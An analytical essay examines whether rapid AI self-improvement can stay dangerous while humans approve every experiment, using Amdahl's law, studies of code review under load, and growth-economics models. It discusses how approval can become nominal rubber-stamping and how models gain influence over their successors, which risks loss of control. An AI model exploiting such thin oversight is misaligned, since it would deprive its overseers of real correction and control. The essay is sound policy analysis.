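# Rapid AI self-improvement with humans fully in the loop

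## Autonomy tests and the objection to them

In recursive self-improvement, an AI model helps to build its successor, which then helps to build the next model, and so on. The statistician and early computer scientist I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and it remained a thought experiment for decades. AI companies now use their own models to write the code and run the experiments for the next ones, and scientists, governments and the companies themselves argue about where to set a limit.

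Many of the proposed limits depend on whether AI systems improve AI on their own, and they allow research to continue as long as people stay in charge of it. The objection is that people using strong AI tools might improve AI just as dangerously fast while approving every experiment, and a limit on autonomy would not restrict them.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company has a model and wants a better one. A researcher has an idea, such as a new way to filter the model's training text. She or a colleague turns it into code. The code runs as an experiment, normally on a small model because a full training run is very expensive. Somebody reads the results and works out whether the gain is real or a fluke. Somebody decides which of the month's changes to include in the next model, and the company trains it. If the new model then helps with the next batch of ideas, the cycle is an AI research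 loop.

AI does much more of the work in some of these steps than in others. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported in its November 2026 *Technical primer* that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

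Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that Claude writes over 80% of the code the company merges. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers as directing and reviewing work rather than typing code. The company counts eight times as much code per engineer as in 2021–2025, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Models have also improved at engineering tasks with a clear score. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview, unreleased at the time, reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. The outlet also noted that nobody has audited these figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

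People still mostly choose the research questions and decide what to keep. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research, but Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explained that the company means Claude can do most of a task by itself once a person has given it a high-level prompt, with people supervising. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent part of that autumn examining Anthropic's research from the inside. It concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

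In a human-approved loop, a person approves every experiment and every training run. Real laboratories are probably less strict, since agents that run experiments all day presumably start many small ones that nobody has checked first. The objection is that even a human-approved loop can be dangerous.

### Autonomy tests and acceleration tests

An autonomy test is a rule or threshold that depends on whether AI systems do AI research without human approval or direction. One example comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Participants at the meeting in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024 issued a list of "red lines" for AI. The signatories included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao and the Turing Award-winning neural network pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers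 In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". It also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", which includes a model building its successor.

That wording is stricter than it looks. It mentions both approval and assistance, so if AI does all the work and a person only clicks "yes", a strict reader could say that the loop crosses the line because there is hardly any assistance. The line also concerns what a system is *able* to do, so a model that could run the whole loop unaided would cross it even inside a company that requires human approval. But the case in the objection doesn't cross the line, even though research goes much faster than before, because people contribute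 to the work and the AI needs them for some of it.

Looser versions of the test are easier to evade. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* includes the statement from the next IDAIS meeting, in Venice, with a bracketed gloss that restates the Beijing list as a ban on systems that can "autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators". Having a person approve each improvement without reviewing it might be enough to escape the word "autonomously". The Beijing group also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, a measure that doesn't mention autonomy.

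An acceleration test measures how much faster AI capabilities are improving, whether people or models do the work. A regulator applying one would compare this year's progress with that of earlier years. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR says she believes the company has already crossed it.

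The two kinds of test are easy to confuse, partly because "recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning. The Los Angeles Times found that some companies use the term for any contribution by AI to improving models, while others reserve it for AI that does the job fully autonomously. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used the broad sense in September 2026, for AI systems that increasingly help to improve the systems that follow them. The AI Security Institute uses the term only for full automation with no human intervention. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing in 2008, used it even more narrowly, for an AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running on.

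A ban on recursive self-improvement in Pachocki's sense would forbid what the leading laboratories already do, while a ban in the institute's sense would probably forbid nothing that any of them does yet. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists what counts as AI-driven self-improvement among the open questions about regulating these companies. Pachocki's broader sense is more useful for this subject, with "fully automated" added where no person takes part.

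Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argued in February 2026 that the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen as one recognisable event, and that in some sense it is happening already. A group of researchers in China has proposed a five-level scale, described in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, that runs from human-led development to systems that improve their own way of improving. Anyone who writes an autonomy test has to choose a point on a scale like this as the threshold.

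### The objection in four steps

1. The danger from AI grows with the pace of AI progress.
2. The pace of AI progress depends on how much useful research gets done, whoever does it.
3. AI tools can raise that amount steeply while people approve every experiment and every training run.
4. So an autonomy test can pass a dangerous research loop.

The three premises imply that the autonomy test can miss some dangers, but not that a human-approved loop is as dangerous as a fully automated one running at the same speed. That stronger conclusion would require pace to be the only thing that matters, and someone who accepts all three premises can still think that autonomy brings dangers of its own.

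The link between danger and pace is well supported. McCandlish wrote that the speed of progress matters because it "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". The AI Security Institute says faster progress could outpace the work of measuring capabilities, assessing risks, and developing and testing safety measures. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months, with potentially enormous consequences for national security. Most of these concerns have little to do with whether a human or an AI wrote the code. For example, a health ministry that needs two years to prepare for a new biological threat would need that long in either case.

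The link between pace and research is less certain. Researchers need computing power to test ideas as well as time to think of them, and the remaining ideas may get harder to find. The AI Security Institute expects some factors to slow progress and others to speed it up. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported after holding a workshop on automated AI research that experts disagree about how rapid and how important it will be.

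Still, some people who study the question closely think more productive human staff would be enough to change the forecast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined a claim that AI had given Anthropic a fourfold labour uplift, meaning that a person gets four times as much research work done with AI as without it. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would be indifferent between its current AI help and a world with no AI help, autonomous or otherwise, in which every technical employee magically worked four hours for every one. The author thought a gain of that size very unlikely, but said that believing in it would mean radically shorter timelines.

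Much of the dispute is over the remaining claim, about approval. It holds only if approving work takes much less time than doing it. If checking a result took as long as producing it, checking would limit the pace and better tools would hardly help. Human researchers remain in control at Anthropic, yet METR found the company's models improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is evidence for the claim, though a doubling is much less than compressing years of progress into months.

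The phrase "closed loop" has two meanings. It can mean that no person is in the loop, which is what autonomy tests look for. It can also mean feedback in the engineering sense, where the output of one round goes into the next, and the objection is about this second meaning. Feedback can be complete even when a person approves every step, because each new model goes back in as a better research assistant. An AI system might also work unattended with little such feedback. Live Science describes one called A-Evolve-Training, which spent four rounds trying out training techniques on a language model and modestly improved its scores. The system used the results to change its approach to later experiments, but the model it improved apparently never took over the research.

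### From Good to the red lines debate

Good's version of the idea involved no people. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. If the danger begins this way, it makes sense to watch for the moment when a machine takes over the design work.

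Cotra, who quoted Good's passage on the blog Planned Obsolescence, found this too all-or-nothing. At the time, GPT-4 was a leading model. It could not do AI research by itself, but some researchers she knew had started giving such models simple tasks, and one researcher put off coding until ChatGPT came back from a six-hour outage. Cotra extended this pattern to a scenario in which researchers delegate a small part of their work, which makes the next generation of models somewhat easier to build. Those models can handle harder tasks, so the researchers delegate more and get a bigger boost. In each round they hand over everything they productively can, and the whole field speeds up.

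On this account, AI may eventually do all the research, but progress could speed up enormously before then. Cotra's post was not about approval or tests, and she left open how much of the acceleration would come before full automation. The objection depends on a good deal of it coming before full automation.

By 2025, a commenter had made the point about approval explicitly in an online discussion of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international limits on AI. A defender of red lines had explained the one on self-improvement as a way to catch the precursors of more dangerous systems. The commenter replied that laboratories already use AI to write code, help design hardware and run evaluations, and asked whether the line would have to cover only fully autonomous improvement. If so, the commenter suggested, having a person rubber-stamp the AI's decisions might not slow an intelligence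 explosion much, especially at an aggressive laboratory. Drawing the line at "somewhat autonomous" instead would require a way to measure how autonomous a laboratory's research is. The commenter wondered whether limiting dangerous capabilities directly would be better. The discussion was conjecture and included no supporting figures.

METR (2026) has since made a closely related criticism of the research-automation section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It objected that the company's reasoning did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

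### Which danger?

"Dangerous" can mean several things here, and the objection fits some of them better than others.

One worry is that progress will outpace safety work and institutions. A faster self-improvement loop gives evaluators, regulators and security teams less time to work on each generation of models. The objection to autonomy tests is strongest here, because this worry depends almost entirely on the pace of progress.

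The case for an autonomy test is stronger when the danger is loss of control over AI, where people become unable to correct or stop systems whose aims differ from theirs. Speed makes this danger worse, but the division of labour may too. The AI Security Institute observes that a generation of models has more influence on its successors when it does more of the research. A person who understands each change before approving it might catch a problem that a faster, unattended process would carry forward.

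Another risk is concentration of power. If one company doubles its pace while its rivals' pace stays the same, after a year it has gained a lead equal to a year of ordinary progress. Whether a single actor can turn such a lead into a decisive one is an open question. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, lists it among the questions on which AI strategy depends. Human approval does little to reduce this risk, since the people approving the experiments may be the ones who end up with the power.

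## How much delay human approval adds

A person takes minutes or hours to approve an experiment, and faster AI does not by itself shorten that time. The objection to autonomy tests holds only if approvals take up a small part of the total research time.

### The ceiling

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster a program can run when only part of it can use many processors at once. The rest takes as long as before, so it limits the gain for the whole program. Amdahl's law also applies to a research project in which AI speeds up everything except the human decisions.

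Suppose the project used to take one unit of time. People still make the decisions, which were a share h of the original work, and AI does everything else s times faster. The decisions take h, as before, and the rest takes (1 − h)/s. Labour uplift is the old time divided by the new time:

labour uplift = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

As s gets larger, (1 − h)/s shrinks towards zero. The uplift rises towards 1/h but can never exceed it.

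A project that used to take ten working days might include half a day of human decisions about which experiments to run and which results to believe, so h is 5%. If AI does the other nine and a half days of work ten times faster, that work takes 0.95 days and the project takes 1.45, an uplift of 6.9. If AI does it a hundred times faster, the project takes about 0.6 days and the uplift is 17. The uplift can't exceed 20 however fast the AI is, because the half day of human decisions remains.

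The 5% is only an illustration, but it fits Anthropic's statement that direction-setting is a "single-digit fraction" of its own work. The phrase is loose, but if it means 9% or less, the ceiling on uplift is above 11. An uplift of 11 or 20 would not make models improve 11 or 20 times faster, because progress also depends on computing power.

If AI also made the decisions, ten times faster than people do, the project would take one day instead of 1.45, so human approval adds less than half a day. With AI a hundred times faster, the fully automated project would take a tenth of a day and the human-approved one six times as long. Approval therefore slows the project a little when AI is moderately fast and a lot when it is extremely fast, provided the decisions still take half a day.

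Research has other slow steps too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. Suppose two of the ten days are training runs that nobody can speed up, and AI does the remaining work ten times faster. The project then takes 3.25 days with human decisions and 2.8 days without them. Approval adds only 16% because the training runs take up most of the time in both cases.

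Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed mix of research tasks, but researchers can change the mix when one task becomes faster. Someone who used to think hard about which five experiments to run might now run fifty and look at the results. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, shows how much this can matter, using Anthropic's claim that its staff merge eight times as much code as before. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If the other half were a strict bottleneck, even infinitely fast coding could only double the output of useful code, so an eightfold rise would be impossible. Kwa instead uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics in which more of one input partly makes up for less of another. It gives a labour uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.8, compared with a maximum of 2 under the strict bottleneck.

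Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5, and he says that others at METR disagree. The calculation also assumes that the extra code is useful, but AI may just write longer code for the same job. Whatever the exact figure, the ceiling of 1/h holds for one particular way of doing research, and when experiments are easy to run, researchers have a reason to switch to ways that need less human judgement for each result.

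### Who decides, and for how long

So far the example has assumed that the researcher works on one project at a time and waits while the AI does its part. In practice, she could make decisions on one project while AI works on two others. If she needs half a day for each, she can finish two a day, which reaches the ceiling of 20 even if AI is only ten times faster. At that point, the limit is how many hours people have for reviewing.

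If a company has 100 reviewers who each spend two hours a day on approvals, they can complete 200 one-hour reviews or 1,200 ten-minute reviews a day. Suppose the company's AI agents propose 1,000 experiments a day. A person approves every experiment that runs in either case, but hour-long reviews leave 800 experiments waiting at the end of the first day, while ten-minute reviews clear them all.

A rule that a person must approve every experiment doesn't set how long that person spends deciding, so h can shrink while the company keeps the rule. In the ten-day project, cutting decision time from four hours to forty minutes raises the ceiling on uplift from 20 to 120. The gain from faster decisions grows as the models improve. If AI is ten times faster, uplift rises only from 6.9 to 9.7, because the AI's own work then takes most of the time. If AI is a hundred times faster, uplift rises from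 17 to 56.

Teams can lower h without cheating. The simplest way is to approve runs in batches. A researcher who wants to try fifty settings of one training method lists them all, and a colleague approves the list in one review instead of fifty. This is sensible when the runs are nearly identical.

Reviewers can also read AI-written summaries instead of the code and logs. A one-page summary takes about as long to read whether the work behind it took an hour or a week. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. A pseudonymous colleague of his says that staff now have to ask one copy of the model to read what another copy produced. Reviewers who work this way still make the decision, but they base it on an AI's account of the work.

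Approving plans instead of individual runs saves more time. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its agents had worked on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents designed every experiment over 800 cumulative hours. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in roughly a week. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People apparently did not approve the individual experiments, so this was not a human-approved loop. If a manager had approved the whole plan on the first morning, a lenient reader might have called it one, and the approval would have added almost no delay.

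The last way, improving the proposals, requires no loss of care. If one experiment in ten leads to a gain, people approve ten experiments for each gain. If better proposals raise that to one in five, people approve only five and can still spend a full hour on each. Anthropic has some evidence that its models' proposals are improving. It asked various models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off on a detour. A Claude model that could see how each session turned out preferred the AI's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for the best model of April 2026. These moments favour the AI because Anthropic picked them for the human's poor choice. On another 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. So the models are not yet better judges than the researchers, but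 better proposals can still reduce the number of wasted experiments.

More reliable agents also need less frequent checks. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) calculates how often a person has to check a long task to keep the chance of an error-free stretch between checks above 80%. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the person has to check every 22 steps. At 99.9%, the same standard requires a check every 223 steps, about a tenth as often.

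### What reviewers did when the work doubled

The most detailed evidence on review under load comes from an ordinary, mid-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The data include 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are merged. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

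By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025 (21.2). AI probably does not explain the whole rise. AI use was not randomised, and early adopters were already unusually productive, so He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. After controlling for company-wide changes each month, they estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller gains, one of which was not statistically significant.

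The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. Careful review per reviewer hardly increased. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

Even so, human reviewers did not keep up. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI took over much of the reviewing, and the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

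The available measures of quality barely moved. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly. These coarse measures miss bugs that nobody has noticed yet and code that works but will be hard to maintain. A steady merge rate is also weaker evidence of quality when the check before merging has become more lenient.

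He and colleagues cannot show that the company's output would have doubled if people had approved every change, because by the end nearly a third of its pull requests had no human review. The waiting times suggest that careful review of every change would have slowed the company down. Among changes that got a written human review, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026. The company reduced the delay by sending fewer changes for written human review. But approving a change without comment presumably takes very little time, so people could probably have approved the unreviewed changes that way without much delay.

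Flat revert rates at a software company are also weak evidence of how well hurried approval would work in AI research. When a product feature breaks, users complain and someone reverts the change, but a training method that only appears to help may not break anything, so the mistake may go into the next model unnoticed. A person who approves an experiment also has to judge it before there are any results. And this company was a favourable place for AI, with no limit on what developers could spend on it and plenty of new code to work on.

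Bodkin and colleagues compared early 2024 with the period from late 2025 to mid-2026 in more than 2,000 public code repositories, most of them belonging to AI developers. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but human comments per thousand lines on these fell by more than half. On pull requests written with AI, the comment rate fell to 36% of the early 2024 rate. Among accounts that submitted hundreds of pull requests a quarter with automated tools, the share with a human review dropped from about half to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people wrote with AI help closed with no explicit review.

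The pattern for ordinary contributors fits the objection, since code is still approved but each line gets less attention. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, though. If AI writes longer code for the same job, reviewers will have less to say about each thousand lines even when they are as careful as ever. Open-source projects also don't show how people review experiments inside a private laboratory.

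### When approval is a real brake

Defenders of human approval can reply that all this describes bad review. Good review takes time, and Anthropic says human code review has become a new bottleneck as its staff produce more code. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Such a tool can improve human review or replace some of it, depending on how reviewers use the time they save.

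Liang gives a theoretical argument that human approval slows AI self-improvement. In his model, a person working with AI has to say what she wants, check the output, correct errors and break the job into pieces. If each of these takes a fixed amount of effort per decision, twice as much work requires twice as much human effort. Better agents lower the effort per decision, but human effort still grows in proportion to the work unless all four kinds of effort fall to zero.

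Liang admits that most of this result follows directly from the assumptions. It also doesn't answer the objection, because proportional effort keeps h above zero but h can still be very small. In Liang's simulations, a more capable agent cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, which would more than double the Amdahl ceiling. Two of his assumptions look especially doubtful for AI research, because automatic tests can check some results without a person, and one high-level instruction can settle many smaller decisions, as when a manager approves a plan.

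Approval can still hold the pace down, but only if each decision takes substantial time, even when the queue is long, and covers a limited amount of work. If careful decisions took two of the ten days in the earlier example, the ceiling on uplift would be 5, and AI ten times faster would give only 3.6. Reviewers also have to understand the work well enough to refuse it, which has to be tested separately.

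The company has to accept the waiting as well. *The final bottleneck*, an essay about software development with AI, argues that when one stage of the work becomes much faster, people have to limit what goes into it. It gives the example of Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests unless they come from trusted contributors. The company that He and colleagues studied had an output target and did the opposite.

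Even careful reviewers with a patient employer may not slow research much if there are enough of them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that automating routine work can give researchers more time for oversight. If the 100 reviewers stopped writing code and spent eight hours a day on approvals instead of two, they could do 800 one-hour reviews a day, up from 200. The company could then run four times as many experiments with the same care, which would help catch mistakes but wouldn't slow the research.

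Chan and colleagues also give reasons why the extra oversight might never happen. A company could use the freed time to make its models more capable, or it could employ fewer researchers, and people under time pressure get careless. A laboratory racing a rival also has a motive to spend less time on review.

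## When faster research speeds itself up

The AI in the ten-day project worked at the same speed throughout, but in an AI research loop it gets faster with each new model. Whether that leads to the explosion Good predicted depends on how much each gain speeds up later research and how much harder the next gain is to find.

### A growth equation

A standard equation from growth economics, adapted to AI software, puts both effects together:

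growth rate of software = k · (uL)^α · C^(1−α) · A^(−β)

A is the level of the software. If A doubles, a company can train an equally good model with half the computing power. L is the number of human researchers and u is labour uplift, so uL is the number of unassisted researchers needed to do the same work. C is experiment compute. The constant k only sets the units.

The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how much research depends on labour rather than experiments. If α is 0.5, doubling labour alone raises growth by 41%, while doubling both labour and experiment compute doubles growth. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts growth by 29% unless something offsets the loss.

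The equation has no term for who approves the experiments. Approval affects how fast software improves only through uplift (u), because time spent on decisions lowers it. Two companies with the same staff, computing power and uplift therefore improve their software at the same rate, even if people approve every run at one and none at the other.

Better software also feeds back into growth through u, because it makes researchers more productive. If u grows in proportion to A^φ while L and C stay fixed, a 1% improvement in the software raises uplift by roughly φ (phi) percent. Growth is then proportional to A^(αφ − β), so it speeds up when αφ > β and slows down when αφ < β.

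If α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and φ = 0.8, doubling the software level raises uplift by 74%, which alone would make growth 32% faster. Ideas also get harder to find, which cuts that faster rate by 19%. Growth ends up 7% faster than before the doubling, so the acceleration is self-sustaining. If φ is only 0.4, the same doubling raises uplift by 32% and growth ends up 7% slower. AI still helps with the research in that case, but not enough to keep progress accelerating.

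### A large jump that fades

When people keep 5% of the original work, uplift can't exceed 20. With α = 0.5, an uplift of 20 makes software improve about 4.5 (√20) times as fast. Software is only part of AI progress, and the rest comes mostly from training models with more computing power. If each contributes half, the pace multiplier is the average of 4.5 and 1, about 2.7.

The software share of one half is a convenient assumption, but published estimates give similar results. Figures collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) imply a share of about 42% if software efficiency triples each year, and about 60% if it grows tenfold. Those shares would give a pace multiplier between 2.5 and 3.1.

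These are speeds at the moment of the jump, before diminishing returns set in. Suppose β is 0.5 and that, without AI, the next doubling of the software level would take eight months. With staff and experiment compute fixed, the following three doublings would take about 11, 16 and 23 months because ideas get harder to find, so all four would take nearly five years. An uplift of 20 divides each of these times by 4.5, so the same four doublings take 13 months. Each doubling still takes longer than the one before, but institutions that needed five years to adapt have just over one.

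Progress can also be self-sustaining without being very fast. Suppose people keep the same 5% of the work, AI does its part faster in direct proportion to A, and β is 0.3. Starting from no AI help, growth accelerates until AI is about 13 times as fast as people and uplift is 8. After that, human decisions take up so much of the remaining time that faster AI no longer makes up for new ideas becoming harder to find. At its peak, software growth is only about 1.3 times its starting rate.

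A fixed human share therefore rules out endless acceleration. As uplift approaches its ceiling, further improvements in the AI barely increase uplift, so φ falls towards zero and αφ eventually drops below β. But the ceiling depends on the human share. With forty-minute decisions, the ceiling is 120, so software can improve about 11 times as fast and the pace multiplier can reach 6. If people spend less and less time per result as the models improve, uplift can keep growing even though a person approves every experiment.

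The blogger Noah Smith doubts that it matters much in practice whether fast progress counts as an intelligence explosion. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he points out that in about three years AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated mathematicians, and nobody calls that an intelligence explosion. His view is reasonable for a health ministry or a regulator with a fixed time to prepare. The distinction still matters for forecasting, because a jump that fades has a rough upper limit, while self-sustaining acceleration may go much further.

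### How strong the feedback is

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), from the research nonprofit Forethought, gives estimates for a world where AI does all the research. It uses a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In the growth equation, r is α/β, and this condition matches the equation's condition for acceleration if φ is 1, meaning that software twice as efficient does the work of twice as many researchers.

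Historical estimates of r range from 0.8 for computer chess to 1.4 for training image-recognition systems and 3.5 for problem-solving programs. After adjusting for new capabilities and limited experiment compute, one analysis that Forethought cites puts r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Another gives a range from 0.5 to 2. Overall, Forethought guesses there is about a 50% chance that software improvements alone would keep progress accelerating.

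That guess leaves out human bottlenecks, so it doesn't apply directly to a loop that needs human approval. If r is 1.2, research keeps accelerating only while φ stays above 0.83. With a fixed human share of 5% and AI that speeds up in proportion to A, φ drops below 0.83 when uplift reaches about 3.3. If r is 2, acceleration lasts until uplift reaches 10. So requiring human approval could plausibly stop the loop from sustaining itself but still allow a large speed-up.

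Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, ask how strong the feedback is today. By their estimates, research effort and software efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so doubling research effort eventually doubles software efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, doubling software efficiency must then at least double research effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, so each point must raise research effort by at least roughly 15%.

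To see how close this is, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period, and for the end they use the fourfold uplift that Anthropic staff reported in a survey. On these figures, the uplift grew by about 9% per point. To meet the threshold, research effort would have had to grow about tenfold over the 16 points.

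They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so the true feedback over this period was probably weaker. The figure also measures only help with labour, and research needs experiments too. With α = 0.5, a fourfold uplift only doubles research effort, and the gain per point is about 4%. With Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 for uplift, the gain is about 3%, a fifth of the threshold.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, estimated in a September 2026 guest post on Smith's blog that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The lower end of his range matches that last calculation. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly by the standards of other technologies, but without a sudden explosion.

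Naam argues in part that AI is still poor at working alone. In OpenAI's internal data, its models finished only 86% of research tasks without human help, even among tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Benchmarks had suggested that AI could work alone for much longer. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. OpenAI's result is good evidence against a fully automated loop in the near future, but weaker evidence against a human-approved one, because a researcher can step in on the one task in seven that goes wrong and still save time on the other six.

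The gap could also be smaller, because the 9% is an average over 16 points and the feedback may have grown stronger along the way. Suppose, for illustration, that uplift had reached only 1.5 after 11 points and then rose to 4 over the last five. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last five points would have added 22%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do think the effect is growing.

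The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham et al. list, but do not use, an estimate by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI that software efficiency improves tenfold a year when post-training is included. If research effort still only triples each year, using that estimate more than doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, slightly below the 9%. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort produces less progress than the calculation assumes, and the threshold should be higher.

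So the evidence leans slightly against self-sustaining acceleration at present. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR that the calibration is very loose and that they cannot rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

### The tasks people keep

The growth equation treats all research labour as one quantity, but Cunningham and colleagues show how progress can stall when AI helps with only some of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes which each use half the computing power, and AI reduces what one of them needs to almost nothing. The total falls by about half, and further progress on that process barely helps. This produces a growth spurt, in which the feedback is strong for a while and then fades. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with new model designs.

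In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones applies a similar idea to research in general. He divides research into many tasks and lets machines do some of them. A bottleneck parameter determines how much the slow tasks hold back the rest. In his main examples, he sets it so that overall speed is a harmonic mean of the task speeds, as in Amdahl's law, and assumes that a third of the budget is spent on machines.

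If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. If AI also took over a quarter of what people do, the limit would be 4 times, and if it took over 90%, 225 times.

These ceilings are higher than Amdahl's law alone would suggest, because the laboratory also shifts its budget. Once machines do most tasks at almost no cost, the laboratory can spend nearly all its money on people for the few remaining tasks. A company could do the same for approvals by hiring more reviewers.

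Jones also calculates that for a tenfold acceleration, AI would have to take over roughly half of the tasks people do now, no matter how good it was at them. If it took over 80%, machines would need to be only about ten times as productive as they are today. People would then still do a fifth of their current tasks, which could include choosing the questions and approving the experiments. This is perhaps the clearest support from economics for the claim that people can stay in the loop while research becomes much faster.

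His figures describe the immediate effect, before ideas get harder to find. They also assume that all research machines improve, including microscopes and telescopes. If AI does only half of the machines' tasks and people keep all of theirs, infinite intelligence raises the rate of progress by just 44%. The evidence for such strong bottlenecks comes from a study of differences between the people on research teams in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That evidence may not apply to AI research, where almost all the work happens on computers. But AI research does depend on experiment compute, which is its equivalent of the telescope.

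### Can thinking replace experiments?

A researcher with unlimited time to think might find better ideas, predict which experiments will fail, and learn more from the ones she runs. But at some point she needs to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Much of the disagreement about self-sustaining acceleration is over how soon that point comes.

The growth equation makes a middle assumption about how easily labour can replace experiments. With α = 0.5, a hundred times as much labour makes software improve ten times as fast, even with no extra computing power. If experiments are harder to replace, the speed-up from an uplift of u might be 2/(1/u + 1), which never exceeds 2. If they are easier to replace, it might be ((√u + 1)/2)². The three formulas give nearly the same answer for small changes in uplift but diverge widely for large ones.

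| Labour uplift | Experiments hard to replace | Growth equation with α = 0.5 | Experiments easy to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 120 | 2.0 | 11 | 36 |

The time people take matters a great deal if experiments are easy to replace, but hardly at all if they are hard to replace. In the second case, shortening human decisions enough to raise uplift from 20 to 120 speeds up software progress by only about 4%. A fully automated laboratory would be barely faster than one where people approve the work, because both would be waiting for computing power. That small speedup couldn't sustain itself.

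The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument Smith quotes, expects each automated researcher to get through about 50 times as much work a week as a person, because it works faster and never stops. Fifty times as much labour would make software improve seven times as fast if α = 0.5, but not quite twice as fast in the hard case. Patel also argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI has become very good, because persistence and ideas from neighbouring fields help a lot and the results can be checked. But checking a proof takes far less computing power than training a model, which weakens the comparison.

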